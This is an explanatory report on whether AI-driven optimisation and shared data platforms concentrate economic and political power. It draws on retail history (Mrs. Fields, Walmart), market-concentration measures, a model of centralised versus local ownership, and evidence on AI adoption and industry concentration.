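# How AI-driven optimisation and shared data systems could concentrate economic and political power

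## What concentration of power means here and how shared systems might cause it

Companies and public bodies increasingly use software to make or propose routine decisions, such as how much stock to send to each shop, what rent to ask for a flat, or which patient to operate on next. They do this mostly to save money or time. Much of this software runs on analytical platforms, which combine data from many institutions and send forecasts, scores or recommendations back to each of them. Some of it is artificial intelligence (AI), which learns its rules from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Some uses ordinary database methods that were already familiar twenty years ago.

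The worry is that systems which institutions adopt to save money may end up determining who is in control. For example, a hospital might buy scheduling software and find a few years later that it cannot change its own schedule without the vendor, even though nobody planned this. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) polled 272 AI experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts ranked the centralisation of power among the five most severe of 24 risks. They estimated an 18 per cent chance of catastrophic harm from it by 2030, or 11 per cent if governments and companies took practical precautions. These estimates are opinions, and they cover a broad category that also includes the unequal sharing of AI's benefits. Whether a particular pricing tool or patient database shifts control to anyone is a separate question, and discussing it requires fairly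 exact terms.

### The terms

Power is the ability to decide what others do or get, including by setting the terms on which they receive a service. A landlord who sets the rent has power over his tenants. *The Concept of Power*, by the political scientist Robert Dahl, gives the classic definition, that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl measured this as a change in probability. If a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99 in 100 chance once his teacher threatens to fail him, the teacher's power over that choice is the difference, 0.98. If the threat doesn't change the probability, the teacher's power over the choice is zero. The same comparison is useful for software, because a manager who would have charged the same price without a program's advice has not given up any control to the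 program.

Concentration means that fewer people or organisations hold a growing share of sales, decisions or control, as when a town's five bakeries become two. Power is entrenched when competition, elections, law or people leaving can no longer easily remove it. The two remaining bakeries are entrenched if they have bought up every suitable lease, but not if a third baker can still rent a shop.

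Optimisation means using software to choose the action that scores best on a stated measure, such as cost, profit or waiting time. A satnav that minimises travel time, for example, may route lorries past a school if the measure doesn't account for the school, so whoever chooses the measure has some power over the result. Record linkage means matching records about the same person or thing across separate databases. A pharmacist who matches a customer to her hospital file may spot two drugs that should never be taken together. Shared analytical infrastructure is a data and decision system that many institutions use but one body runs or controls. One example that already affects most adults is the credit bureau, which collects repayment records from many lenders and gives each of them a score in return.

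A switching cost is everything a user must spend or lose to move to another system. For someone changing to another make of phone, it includes the price of new apps and the old messages that will not transfer. Lock-in occurs when this cost exceeds the gain from a better supplier, so the user stays with the current one.

### Economic power and political power

Economic power works through prices, terms and market share; *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) defines it as the ability to allocate or withhold resources. Political power works through coercion, elections and law. Its core is what the sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *Economy and Society*, called *Herrschaft*: the probability that a given group of people will obey a given command. A supermarket chain can refuse a farmer's milk and perhaps ruin him, but it cannot fine him, jail him or remove him from the electoral roll. The economist Luigi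 Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, points out that 69 of the 100 largest companies and governments by revenue in 2015 were companies, but that even the largest of these could not wage war or legally detain people.

Economic power does not automatically bring political power, or the reverse, but money can buy political influence. The East India Company began in 1600 with a trading monopoly meant to last 15 years. It kept some of that monopoly until 1833 by lending to the Treasury, lobbying and bribing. Zingales calls this a "Medici vicious circle", in which money buys political power, which then makes more money. He argues that whether the circle forms depends on factors outside the market, including the state of the media, the independence of prosecutors and judges, and campaign finance law. Such a circle can also break. In the United States, a 1907 ban on corporate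 contributions to federal candidates and a stronger antitrust law in 1914 began to weaken the political influence of railway, oil and steel fortunes.

There is modern evidence for the first half of the loop. In *Political Power and Market Power*, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2025) followed American companies over two decades and found that mergers were associated with a rise of 15 to 35 per cent in lobbying spending by the merging firms, or $70,000 to $180,000 a year for a typical one. They argue that firms in a competitive industry would compete away the gains from a favourable rule, whereas a merged firm can keep them. Their 2024 working paper found a weaker link between mergers and campaign contributions. These figures measure what firms spend seeking influence and do not show that they gain it.

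Political power can also grow without economic power. A government agency that links its databases may gain much more power over citizens without selling anything, and market statistics will not show the change.

### Measuring concentration, and what the measure misses

For markets there is a standard measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). The economist Albert Hirschman devised a version of it in 1945 for his study of foreign trade, because, as Conversable Economist's *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2020) recounts, he wanted to capture "control by the few" and measures of inequality did not. (A market with two equal firms is perfectly equal.) The recipe is to square each firm's percentage share and add up the results. With shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent,

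HHI = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

A single firm with the whole market scores 10,000, the maximum. Squaring gives big firms extra weight. Four firms with a quarter each score 2,500, while four with 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent score 9,412, although the top four sell everything in both markets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* classes a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated. In a highly concentrated market, the American authorities presume that a merger is likely to add to market power if it raises the index by more than 100 points. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, the index would rise by 400.

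The index measures concentration well, but it does not measure power. *The Surprising Hybrid Pedigree of Measures of Diversity and Economic Concentration* (Adajar, Berndt and Conti) supports its continued use, provided one accepts that its link to market power is "equivocal". The score also depends on whether one counts organisations or countries. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the developers of the most capable AI models a score of about 490 for 2025, counting each organisation separately. Grouped by country, the same industry scores about 5,500 on provisional figures for 2026, because nearly all of it is in the United States and China.

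The index has a bigger gap when firms share a system, because it doesn't measure the influence of whoever runs that system. If ten haulage firms that each carry a tenth of a region's freight all let the same dispatch program choose their loads and quote their prices, their shares don't change and the index stays at 1,000, but one operator now influences every quote. The operator's own sales don't reveal this influence either, since its licence fees might come to only 1 per cent of what the hauliers earn. Akimitsu uses gallium to show that buyers can depend heavily on something they spend little on. The metal is a negligible part of the cost of a computer chip, so even a steep rise in its price barely changes what the chip costs, but the chip can't be made without it. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary supply and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

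Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, adds that regulators who look at one market at a time miss firms that gather data in one market and use it in another. She proposes asking who decides which parties may use the data and on what conditions. That question applies equally to a public platform that sells nothing.

### Four routes to control

Cost is the simplest route. A forecasting or scheduling system is expensive to build, while running it for one more shop costs next to nothing. Take a system that costs 10 million a year and saves each shop 50,000. A chain with 1,000 shops pays 10,000 per shop and keeps 40,000. A chain with 200 shops breaks even, and one with 50 would lose money on every shop. Lower costs therefore favour whoever can spread the system over more activity. (Whether decisions inside a firm should then move to headquarters is a further question, for which economists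 have a formal model that the retail chains will illustrate.)

The small chain can rent a system instead of building one. A supplier that builds one system for fifty chains can offer each of them something like what the giant has. That narrows their gap with the giant, but all fifty then rely on one supplier, which is how the second route to concentration begins. Each institution has an incentive to join because it keeps the saving, while much of the harm from a stronger operator falls on everyone else.

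Users then come to depend on the platform. Zingales describes the purchase of a customised machine. Several manufacturers may compete for the order, but once work has begun, the half-built machine is worth more to this buyer than to anyone else, and the chosen manufacturer can probably finish it most cheaply, so the two depend on each other. No contract foresees everything, and the party with the decision rights (the authority to decide how an asset or organisation is used) does better when something unforeseen comes up. Dependence on a platform is more one-sided, since a hospital that has retired its old software and let its analysts go needs the platform badly, while a platform with a hundred hospitals can manage without one of them. Hirschman saw the same imbalance in trade between large and small states, and thought the large state could turn it into political power. One can cost the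 dependence in a given case item by item, as with the NHS Federated Data Platform.

The last way a shared system might concentrate power is by giving its operator more information than any of its users have. If ten insurers use the same system, each knows its own claims, but the company that runs the system may be able to see all of them, and none of the insurers can check its overall picture. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Lecture I* (2024) that systems which stand between people can in principle record every aspect of the dealings that pass through them, and that this gives whoever runs them unprecedented means of enforcement. In practice, a contract or the system's technical design may keep the operator from looking. The advantage may also not last. Radsch thinks control of data does entrench firms, but cites economists who doubt it where customers use several services at once,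 where extra data adds less and less, or where rivals can find a substitute.

### Why each may join and all may lose

The second route is the least intuitive, so consider an invented example in which ten institutions can join a shared platform. Each saves 10 by joining. But each one that joins also strengthens the operator's bargaining position, which costs each of the ten 2, whether or not it has joined. Institutions that stay out might still bear this cost because rival suppliers lose customers and close, or because the operator's terms become the standard for the whole sector.

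| Institutions that have joined | Result for each one inside | Result for each one outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +8 | −2 |
| 5 | 0 | −10 |
| 6 | −2 | −12 |
| 10 | −10 | – |

Joining is always better for the individual, which gains 10 and adds only 2 to its own costs. When five have already joined, an outsider is at −10 and can improve to −2 by joining. The others have the same incentive, and once all ten have joined, each has saved 10 and lost 20, so each is 10 worse off than if the platform had never existed. Leaving alone does not help, because the leaver gives up its saving of 10 and avoids only 2 in costs, which takes it from −10 to −18. To do better, all ten would have to leave together or bargain together.

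The result depends on the size of the cost. With ten institutions and a saving of 10, the trap arises only if the cost is above 1 and below 10. If it were 0.5 instead of 2, full membership would leave everyone 5 better off. The result also depends on outsiders sharing the cost. If only members bore it, the fifth to join would break even and the sixth would refuse. On many platforms, new members also benefit the others by adding data or sharing overheads, which counteracts the cost. Whether real costs are as large as in the example is an empirical question.

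Traps like this do exist. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, with real money at stake. TikTok users wanted $55 on average to give it up for four weeks while everyone else kept using it, but would have paid $24 on average for the whole campus, themselves included, to go without it. Only 5 per cent of respondents said they would prefer a world without the Maps app, which has no social side. The journal version, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, shows that the usual way of valuing a product, which takes everyone else's use as given, makes the two social platforms studied look beneficial, but their estimated value turns negative once harm to non-users is included. Adding up what each hospital or landlord saves on a shared system could mislead in the same way. However,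 the students kept using the platforms mostly for fear of missing out, which is very different from an operator's bargaining power, and the experiment did not estimate what institutions lose when their neighbours join a data platform.

### What a case has to show

Four questions decide how far any real system bears out the worry.

1. Who gained control, and over what? Dahl's subtraction applies: one has to compare what people did with the system and what they would have done without it. He also separates the base of power, the resources someone could use, from its use. An operator that holds a great deal of data has a base.
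2. By which route did the control move? A chain that grew because its costs fell calls for a different response from a supplier whose customers cannot leave.
3. How much was due to AI? If a plain database with fixed rules would have done the same, better AI will not necessarily make matters worse, and rules written for AI may miss the problem altogether.
4. Could it be reversed, and by what means? *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who claims it must explain why the available means of correction fail. Those means are competition, election, law and exit, and they can work on positions that look unassailable. Zingales recalls the video rental chain Blockbuster, whose network of shops was a huge barrier to any competitor until people could rent films over the internet.

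## Retail chains: moving decisions from stores to headquarters

Retail chains began handing shop managers' decisions to software in the 1980s. Mrs. Fields Cookies opened its first shop in Palo Alto, California, in 1977, and by 1986 it owned 350. The company kept cookies on sale for at most two hours. A manager who baked too many had to give the rest to charity, and one who baked too few lost sales. In the first shop, the co-founder, Debbi Fields, had decided how many to bake herself, hour by hour.

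Randy Fields, who co-founded Mrs. Fields Cookies with his wife Debbi, had studied statistics and AI and wanted software that would make decisions as she did. In Dan Power's *Thought Leader Interview* (2004), he recalled wishing he could put her into a "human Xerox machine" and place a copy in every shop. The system he built, Retail Operations Intelligence, reached the shops in about 1985 and ran on the Tandy TRS-80, an early home computer. It compared sales with the forecast throughout the day and revised the baking schedule. It combined ordinary statistics with an inference engine, a program that applies stored rules to new facts. Fields called it AI, although people had supplied its rules.

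*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) lists the decisions the software took over: when to mix dough and when to bake, which varieties to favour, whether to call in extra staff, and when to hand out free samples. The software also set hourly sales goals (Los Angeles Times, 1987). Debbi Fields told a business magazine that year that a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

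Other accounts make the change sound smaller. A year earlier, in the Los Angeles Times' *Mrs. Fields Shares a Recipe*, Debbi Fields had said that success depended on people because so much of the daily work in the shops involved "judgment calls". Randy Fields described the program's output as suggestions, which freed managers from paperwork so that they could look after customers. Both founders had reasons to present the system favourably, and by 2004 Randy Fields was selling its descendants to other retailers. To settle how much control moved using Dahl's comparison, we would need to know how often a manager would have baked something different without the program. At the least, managers stopped doing the forecasting and scheduling but remained responsible for customers and the quality of the cookies. Randy Fields expected them to lose more. He told Power that the aim of such software was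 to eliminate managers, leaving a few people to handle the unusual decisions across many shops.

The company ran into financial trouble despite its control over baking. It opened 225 shops between 1985 and 1988, according to the University of New Hampshire's *Debbi Fields*, and some of them were in places where few people walked past. In 1993, burdened with debt, it agreed to give its lenders a stake of nearly 80 per cent. In the Los Angeles Times' *Forever Chipper*, Debbi Fields blamed bad advice from property scouts. Although software guided the baking, by the time of that article the company chose sites by studying population charts and sending someone it trusted to count the passers-by outside a proposed shop.

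Beginning in 1987, Walmart linked every store to its headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, through what was then the largest private satellite network in the United States, so staff there could see the sales of each product as they happened. In 1991 it added Retail Link, a system that automatically generated restocking orders for each store and shared live sales data with suppliers. Managers at headquarters, each in charge of a category of goods, replaced store managers in choosing which items a store would carry and in what quantity. This required a database, a forecast and a fast connection, but very little AI.

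### How much did software have to do with the rise of chains?

At Mrs. Fields and Walmart, decisions moved up within one firm. Decisions also move when a chain drives an independent shopkeeper out of business, because she no longer makes any for her shop. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite census-based figures in which single-shop firms' share of American retail sales and jobs fell from roughly half to a third between 1977 and 2007. *What New Census Data Show about the State of Independent Retail* (2010), by the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a campaign group, reports that independents' share of retail spending fell from nearly half in 1982 to 28 per cent in 2007. *What Happens When Wal-Mart Comes to Town* (2024) reports that chains with 100 or more stores made up 0.07 per cent of retail firms in 1997 and took 37 per cent of sales.

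Jarmin, Klimek and Miranda (2009), in *The Role of Retail Chains*, show that retail sales began moving to chains long before giant stores appeared or computers were widely used in retail, so software cannot have started the shift. Single-shop retailers had 70.4 per cent of sales in 1948, 60.2 per cent in 1967 and 39 per cent in 1997. Their share fell by about 0.54 percentage points a year between 1948 and 1967. A rough calculation suggests that if it had kept falling at that pace, it would have been about 44 per cent in 1997. The actual share was only 5 points lower, and computers are just one of several possible explanations for that difference.

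Walmart's arrival in Independence, Iowa, is a good example of economic power over a town. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) uses it to illustrate what Walmart's information systems did to small towns, but the store took sales from other shops two years before the company's satellite network started. In 1985, its first full year, the store sold $10 million of goods while the town's total retail sales rose by only $2.1 million, so most of its trade must have come from other shops. A dozen local businesses closed over the next four years. The mayor said the town had had little choice, because Walmart would otherwise have built nearby and people would have driven there.

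Computers probably helped the chains pull further ahead. Research from 2004, reviewed by Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Krizan, found that large chains accounted for a disproportionate share of retailers' spending on information technology and were the only retailers whose productivity rose with that spending. *Productivity Dispersion and Structural Change in Retail Trade* (Smith, Blackwood and colleagues, 2024) found that established chain stores sold 9 to 20 per cent more per hour of work than established single shops in the same industry. Yet grocery stores, which were among the first to adopt barcodes and computerised stock control, had slow or negative productivity growth for most of the three decades the paper covers.

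Many independent shops remained productive. Smith and colleagues found 36 per cent of single shops among the most productive 40 per cent of all stores, close to the 40 per cent expected if they were exactly as productive as other stores. New independents also kept opening at a high rate. *The Evolution of National Retail Chains*, a Census Bureau working paper covering 1977 to 2007, attributes the chains' gains mainly to their new stores surviving much longer. Lower costs and longer survival therefore increased the chains' share of retail, but this falls short of entrenchment because independents could still enter the market, even though they were more likely to close.

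### Hayek's argument for leaving decisions where the knowledge is

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek made an argument about whole economies that also supports leaving decisions to individual shops. In the 1930s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets. Hayek replied that no board could have enough, because much of the knowledge that matters is specific to a time and place and quickly goes out of date. Examples are which lorry is about to leave half empty and which warehouse has spare stock during a shortage. Some of it is tacit knowledge, which people cannot easily write down or pass on, like a baker's sense that the dough needs a few more minutes.

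Hayek concluded that the people who have such knowledge should make the decisions that depend on it. Market prices would then coordinate their decisions. For example, when a mine closes and the price of tin rises, manufacturers use less tin without needing to know about the closure.

The argument identifies two obstacles to central planning: people on the spot may be unable to pass on what they know, and even if they could pass on everything, no single mind could work through it all. A machine might remove only one of these obstacles.

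A retail chain is a limited test of the argument, because headquarters allots goods to its stores without a market, much as a planning board would. But a chain that plans badly loses customers to other shops, as Mrs. Fields did, while people living under a national planning board have nowhere else to buy. Running 5,000 stores successfully from one office would therefore not show that one office could run an economy.

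### When does it pay to centralise?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig built a mathematical model of Hayek's two obstacles to work out when AI would remove them. The model draws on the theory illustrated by Zingales's half-built machine, that ownership matters because contracts cannot cover every eventuality. Their example is a café franchise with a headquarters and two local managers.

The three parties first settle who owns the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as a manager learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat or headquarters improving the brand. Finally, they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each party the average amount it adds across every order in which the three could join the venture. The two managers can achieve nothing together without headquarters. Since nobody keeps the full value of their own effort, everyone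 does less than would be best for the group. The better form of ownership is the one that gets more useful effort out of them.

Four quantities determine the result.

- λ (lambda) is the gain from coordinating assets, and is at least 1. If a manager's extra effort adds 100 when headquarters works with her café alone, and 150 when it directs her café together with others, λ is 1.5.
- α (alpha) is the share of value a manager can realise alone, between 0 and 1. If the same effort would add 20 without headquarters, α is 0.2.
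- N is the number of cafés, each with its own manager.
- K is the number of cafés whose information headquarters can process in time to coordinate them.

In the first case, Hayek's world, a café manager cannot pass her knowledge on to anyone else, and the café is assumed to be worthless without it. Headquarters gains nothing by owning the café, because it still needs her to run it. But ownership matters a good deal to the manager. If she owns the café, she can still profit from what she has learned about local tastes after falling out with the franchiser. As an employee, she would leave with nothing, so she would have less reason to study those tastes. Local ownership is therefore better. The assumption that the café is worthless without her is strong, because real chains replace managers routinely, though they usually lose some sales.

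If AI can extract a manager's knowledge and pass it to headquarters, central ownership is better in the two-manager model whenever λ exceeds 1 + 3α.

The threshold comes from comparing a manager's incentives under the two forms of ownership. Suppose an extra week of her effort adds 60 when she works with headquarters and only her own café is involved. The Shapley rule gives that situation a weight of one sixth, and gives a weight of one half to what she could do alone. The remaining third goes to all three working together, which is worth the same whoever owns the cafés, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If she owns her café, the week earns her 10 from the first situation and 30α from the second, which makes 16 when α is 0.2. If headquarters owns both cafés, she can earn nothing alone, but coordination multiplies the first amount by λ, so she earns 10λ. Central ownership therefore gives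 her the stronger incentive when λ is above 1 + 3α, which is 1.6 in this example.

This also explains why the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés as when the managers do. Above the threshold, the same is true of the managers, so central ownership is better. Below it, central ownership makes the managers work less and headquarters work harder, and either effect could be larger. A λ of 1.4 in this example therefore wouldn't settle whether the managers should own the cafés.

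The last result brings in Hayek's second obstacle. If headquarters can keep up with only K of its N cafés, the gain from coordination reaches only those K. Assuming that the managers are all alike, central ownership is better whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and an α of 0.2, the bracket is 1 + 0.2 × 11/9, or about 1.24. Multiplying this by N/K gives the thresholds. The last column repeats the calculation for managers who can do much more on their own.

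| Cafés headquarters can process (K), out of 10 | λ must exceed, if α = 0.2 | λ must exceed, if α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.98 |

When headquarters can follow only two of the ten cafés, the formula favours central ownership only if coordination makes effort more than six times as valuable. When it can follow all ten, a gain of about a quarter is enough. In the model's terms, Walmart's satellite network raised K. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise it much further and to make more local knowledge transferable. They suggest that software trained on detailed till records in Bentonville can now reveal more about a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream than a shopkeeper knows.

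The mathematics is sound, but the chapter doesn't estimate λ or α for a real business, so readers can't tell whether the model describes any particular chain. The model also assumes that coordination multiplies the value of effort by the same amount whether headquarters links two cafés or a thousand, which the two economists call a strong assumption.

### Efficiency is not the same as a fair share, or as political power

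In the model, "better" means a larger total for the parties to divide, however they divide it. Brynjolfsson and Benzell give an example of a harsh division between a wholesaler and a retailer who sell goods together. At first they split the revenue equally, because each has knowledge the other needs. Then new technology lets the wholesaler learn everything the retailer knows about local demand, and he pays the retailer only for his labour. Each unit in the table is one thirty-second of the paper's unit, to avoid fractions.

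| | Each needs the other's knowledge | Wholesaler has all the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 8 | 16 |
| Total left after the cost of effort | 6 | 8 |
| Wholesaler's part of what is left | 3 | 8 |
| Retailer's part of what is left | 3 | 0 |

Revenue doubles and the total surplus rises by a third, so the change is efficient, but these totals don't show how the retailer fares. He puts in twice as much effort as before and receives just enough to compensate him for it. He has lost his bargaining power because he no longer knows anything the wholesaler doesn't. In practice, a retailer might keep some of the surplus, for example if several wholesalers competed for him.

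Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss political power separately from their equations, so the condition λ > 1 + 3α does not imply that a chain such as Walmart would gain political influence. They think that large centralised firms may lobby more effectively and that those that control information may shape public debate, but that the political danger depends more on whether power is accountable than on centralisation itself. They also suggest that people may invest less in skills that no longer give them leverage, and leave open how this would affect democracy.

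### Where decisions would stay local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why some decisions would stay where they are. Software that learns from past data performs poorly in rare situations because there is little data on them. It may predict the Friday rush well but fail when a burst water main closes the street. People can often generalise from one or two examples, and they are still better than software at reading a face or a tone of voice.

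Even an economy run entirely by AI would also leave some decisions to machines on the spot, because a decision needed within milliseconds cannot wait for a signal to travel to a distant computer and back. This matters more for a drone or a trading system than for a biscuit shop, where a baking schedule can arrive a second late without harm.

Laws can also keep decision-making dispersed. Merger rules can stop firms from combining, privacy rules can prevent them from pooling data, and licensing rules can require a qualified person to decide, as with pilots and doctors. People may also prefer a human in some roles even where a machine would do as well, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention judges, coaches and therapists.

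They expect the technical exceptions to cover less of the economy as AI improves, though the decline may not be steady, because local judgement is especially useful in turbulent times. The exceptions also give shop managers only limited protection. Randy Fields agreed that people handle unusual events best, but he saw this as a reason to employ far fewer managers, because unusual events don't happen very often.

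### Goldfarb's reply

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the chapter, the economist Avi Goldfarb accepts that AI could centralise decisions in this way but argues that it could equally do the reverse. In a franchise, he points out, the local routines are mostly in the manual already, and headquarters holds the tacit knowledge that is hard to write down, for example about marketing and supply chains. If AI makes that knowledge transferable, franchisees could acquire it and may no longer need the franchiser.

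Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that the logic can run in this direction, but think that central ownership will still win where coordination matters a great deal. The history of Mrs. Fields suggests another problem with Goldfarb's argument. The know-how in its software came largely from the founder and passed from headquarters to the shops, as he describes, but the shops gained no independence from it. They received her judgement as a schedule, and the company owned both the program and the premises. A manager who could have taken the program to a shop of her own would have been in a very different position. Randy Fields later told Perishable Pundit that any business could use the same method of finding out what the best managers do and building it into the system.

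Goldfarb also suggests that AI may give individuals abilities that only large organisations used to have. The owner of one restaurant, for example, could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge. He thinks access may spread fast, as it did with personal computers and mobile phones. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Platforms can also coordinate businesses without owning them. Millions of small sellers handle payments and logistics through Amazon's marketplace or Shopify, which supplies software for online shops, but still make their own business decisions.

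These sellers keep decisions that a Walmart store manager has lost. But they rely on a platform whose terms they don't set, so part of the control may have moved to the platform's operator instead of to a headquarters. Goldfarb doubts that a model of a firm can support conclusions about socialism, and notes that the same reasoning would let him predict a new age of democratic capitalism from his own argument. He adds that giving everyone powerful tools also gives them to people who want to commit cyberattacks or build weapons.

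Even if every firm could use the same AI, who gains most would depend on what the AI can do. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models an economy in which AI has tacit knowledge and is available to every firm. If the AI can only advise, the least knowledgeable people benefit most, because it helps them with hard problems and doesn't compete for their routine work. If it can also do the work, total output is higher, but the most knowledgeable people gain most. A shop assistant would therefore have good reason to care whether the chain's software advises him or replaces him, even if competing chains had the same software.

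Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's disagreement with Goldfarb, however, depends on what they assume about access to AI. Goldfarb says his case depends critically on his assumption, and objects that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason why AI should spread less widely than earlier technologies. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, if only headquarters has capable AI, K rises and α stays low, so the threshold for central ownership falls. If shopkeepers can use AI independently, α rises as well. With ten cafés that headquarters can follow completely, increasing α from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the threshold from a coordination gain of about a quarter to one of nearly double. Central ownership could still be better below that threshold, but the formula would no longer guarantee it.

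The earlier spread of computers only partly supports Goldfarb's argument. Small shops could buy computers too, but it was the large chains whose productivity rose with their spending on technology. One plausible reason is that a forecasting program is more useful to a firm with sales records from a thousand shops than to a firm with records from one. If the same is true of AI, independent shopkeepers will need both a good model and other shops' data, which they will have to get from whoever collects it.

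## Firms in the United States and China: has AI made industries more concentrated?

Computers seem to have helped large retail chains more than small shops, and AI may at first have had a similar effect in many other industries. American industries that hired more AI staff between 2010 and 2018 also became more concentrated. That link nearly disappears in the data for 2019 to 2025, and small businesses have started up in greater numbers since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. It is harder to establish whether AI is now making industries less concentrated.

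### 2010 to 2018: the larger firms gained

Few companies publish what they spend on AI, so Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, counted the people who work on it. Using 180 million American job advertisements, they scored each skill by the share of advertisements asking for it that also mentioned AI or one of its main branches, such as machine learning. TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning, scored 0.9, while Microsoft Office scored 0.003. They then looked for the highest-scoring skills in a database of résumés covering about 64 per cent of the American workforce to calculate the share of AI workers at each listed company in each year. They left technology companies out of the main analysis.

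Among the remaining 1,052 firms, those that hired more AI workers grew faster. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely firms differ) in the share of AI workers was associated with an extra 19.5 per cent growth in sales over eight years, or about 2 per cent a year. The extra growth in employment was almost as large.

The firms that invested in AI had not been growing faster beforehand, and their sales picked up only two or three years afterwards. This suggests that they did not invest simply because success had given them more money to spend on AI staff. Babina and colleagues also looked at firms that had long recruited from universities strong in AI research. When demand for AI staff rose sharply, these firms could hire them more easily, for reasons that had little to do with the firms' prospects in 2010. They grew faster too, which makes it more likely that AI caused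 some of the growth.

Extra AI staff brought no extra sales growth in the smallest third of listed firms, but about 18 per cent in the middle third and 20 per cent in the largest. The gains were not limited to a few giants, and leaving out the largest 5 per cent of firms made little difference to the overall result.

Firms that invested in AI grew by selling new products rather than by cutting costs. They registered more trademarks and about 23 per cent more product patents, but their costs rose roughly in line with their sales, and sales per worker did not change. Babina and colleagues think large firms gained more because they had more data to learn from, such as a biotech company's big private collection of molecular samples.

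Babina and colleagues found that, across 275 industries, a one-standard-deviation rise in the share of AI workers was associated with a rise of about 120 points in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration and 1.4 percentage points in the largest firm's share of sales. In a highly concentrated market, a merger that raised the index by slightly less than this would worry American authorities. The statistical evidence for the link is fairly weak after adjusting for industries' size and wages. Census figures that include private companies show a larger rise in concentration, but for these the researchers could measure AI hiring only at listed firms. They warn that AI did not necessarily cause the change, because industries that invested heavily in it may have differed in other ways.

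### 2019 to 2025: the link fades

*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, repeated the industry comparison using job advertisements and extended it to 2025. It also examined markups, the amount by which a firm's price exceeds its costs. The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the share of advertisements for workers with AI skills.

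| | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest firm's share of sales | +8.1 percentage points | +0.1 percentage points |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | +30% | +0.6% |
| Ratio of price to cost | +5% | +4% |

The figures in the two concentration rows fall almost to zero, while the markup figure hardly changes. Firms in the industries that adopted AI fastest were therefore still widening their margins after 2019, even though the leading firms were no longer increasing their lead. The early markup figure is open to doubt, because Babina and colleagues found no change in the markups of firms that invested in AI up to 2018.

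The size of the effect is also uncertain. For the same years, Firooz and colleagues estimate an effect on the largest firm's share of 8 percentage points, nearly six times the 1.4 points estimated by Babina and colleagues. Firooz and colleagues used job advertisements instead of résumés, and covered only 88 industries, each with at least five listed firms. The estimate for later years has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. That rules out an effect of 8 points but not one of 1.4, so the link may have weakened without vanishing.

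Firooz and colleagues suspect that smaller firms have begun to catch up. They cite Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (2026), who found that better ways of processing raw data, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, helped small firms that made less use of AI and so reduced concentration. Firooz and colleagues cannot observe this catching up directly because their data cover only listed companies, which employ about a quarter of American workers, and leave out most of the small firms that might be catching up.

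Another possible explanation is that job advertisements have become a worse measure of AI use. In 2015 a company that wanted AI usually had to hire specialists, but now it can subscribe to an AI service without advertising any AI jobs. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 executives and found that small firms' AI spending goes mostly on running costs such as subscriptions. If job advertisements miss much of this use, the link between AI use and concentration could look weaker than it is.

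### How wider use could reduce concentration

Firooz and colleagues built a model to explain why AI might first raise concentration and then lower it. The explanation depends on the fixed cost of adopting AI, which includes retraining staff and reorganising work.

Suppose, as an invented example, that adopting AI costs any firm 100,000 a year and cuts its other costs by 2 per cent. A firm with costs of 20 million saves 400,000, so it adopts. A firm with costs of 2 million would save only 40,000, so it does not. The large firm can now charge less than the small one and takes some of its customers.

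Then AI improves, and the saving rises to 6 per cent. The large firm now saves 1.2 million and can expand again. But the small firm would save 120,000, which is more than the fixed cost, so it adopts AI too and wins back some customers. Better AI therefore raises concentration while few firms use it, because the gains of existing users matter more, but lowers it once many smaller firms are close to the point where adoption pays and their gains outweigh those of existing users.

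In the model, firms differ in their productivity, φ (phi), and each chooses the larger of two profits:

profit = max{πₐ(φ) − Ωφ, πₙ(φ)}.

Here πₐ is the firm's profit with AI, πₙ is its profit without AI, and Ωφ is the cost of adoption. This cost rises with productivity, but more slowly than the benefit does, so the firms that adopt AI are those above a certain productivity threshold. Cheaper AI or a lower Ω reduces that threshold.

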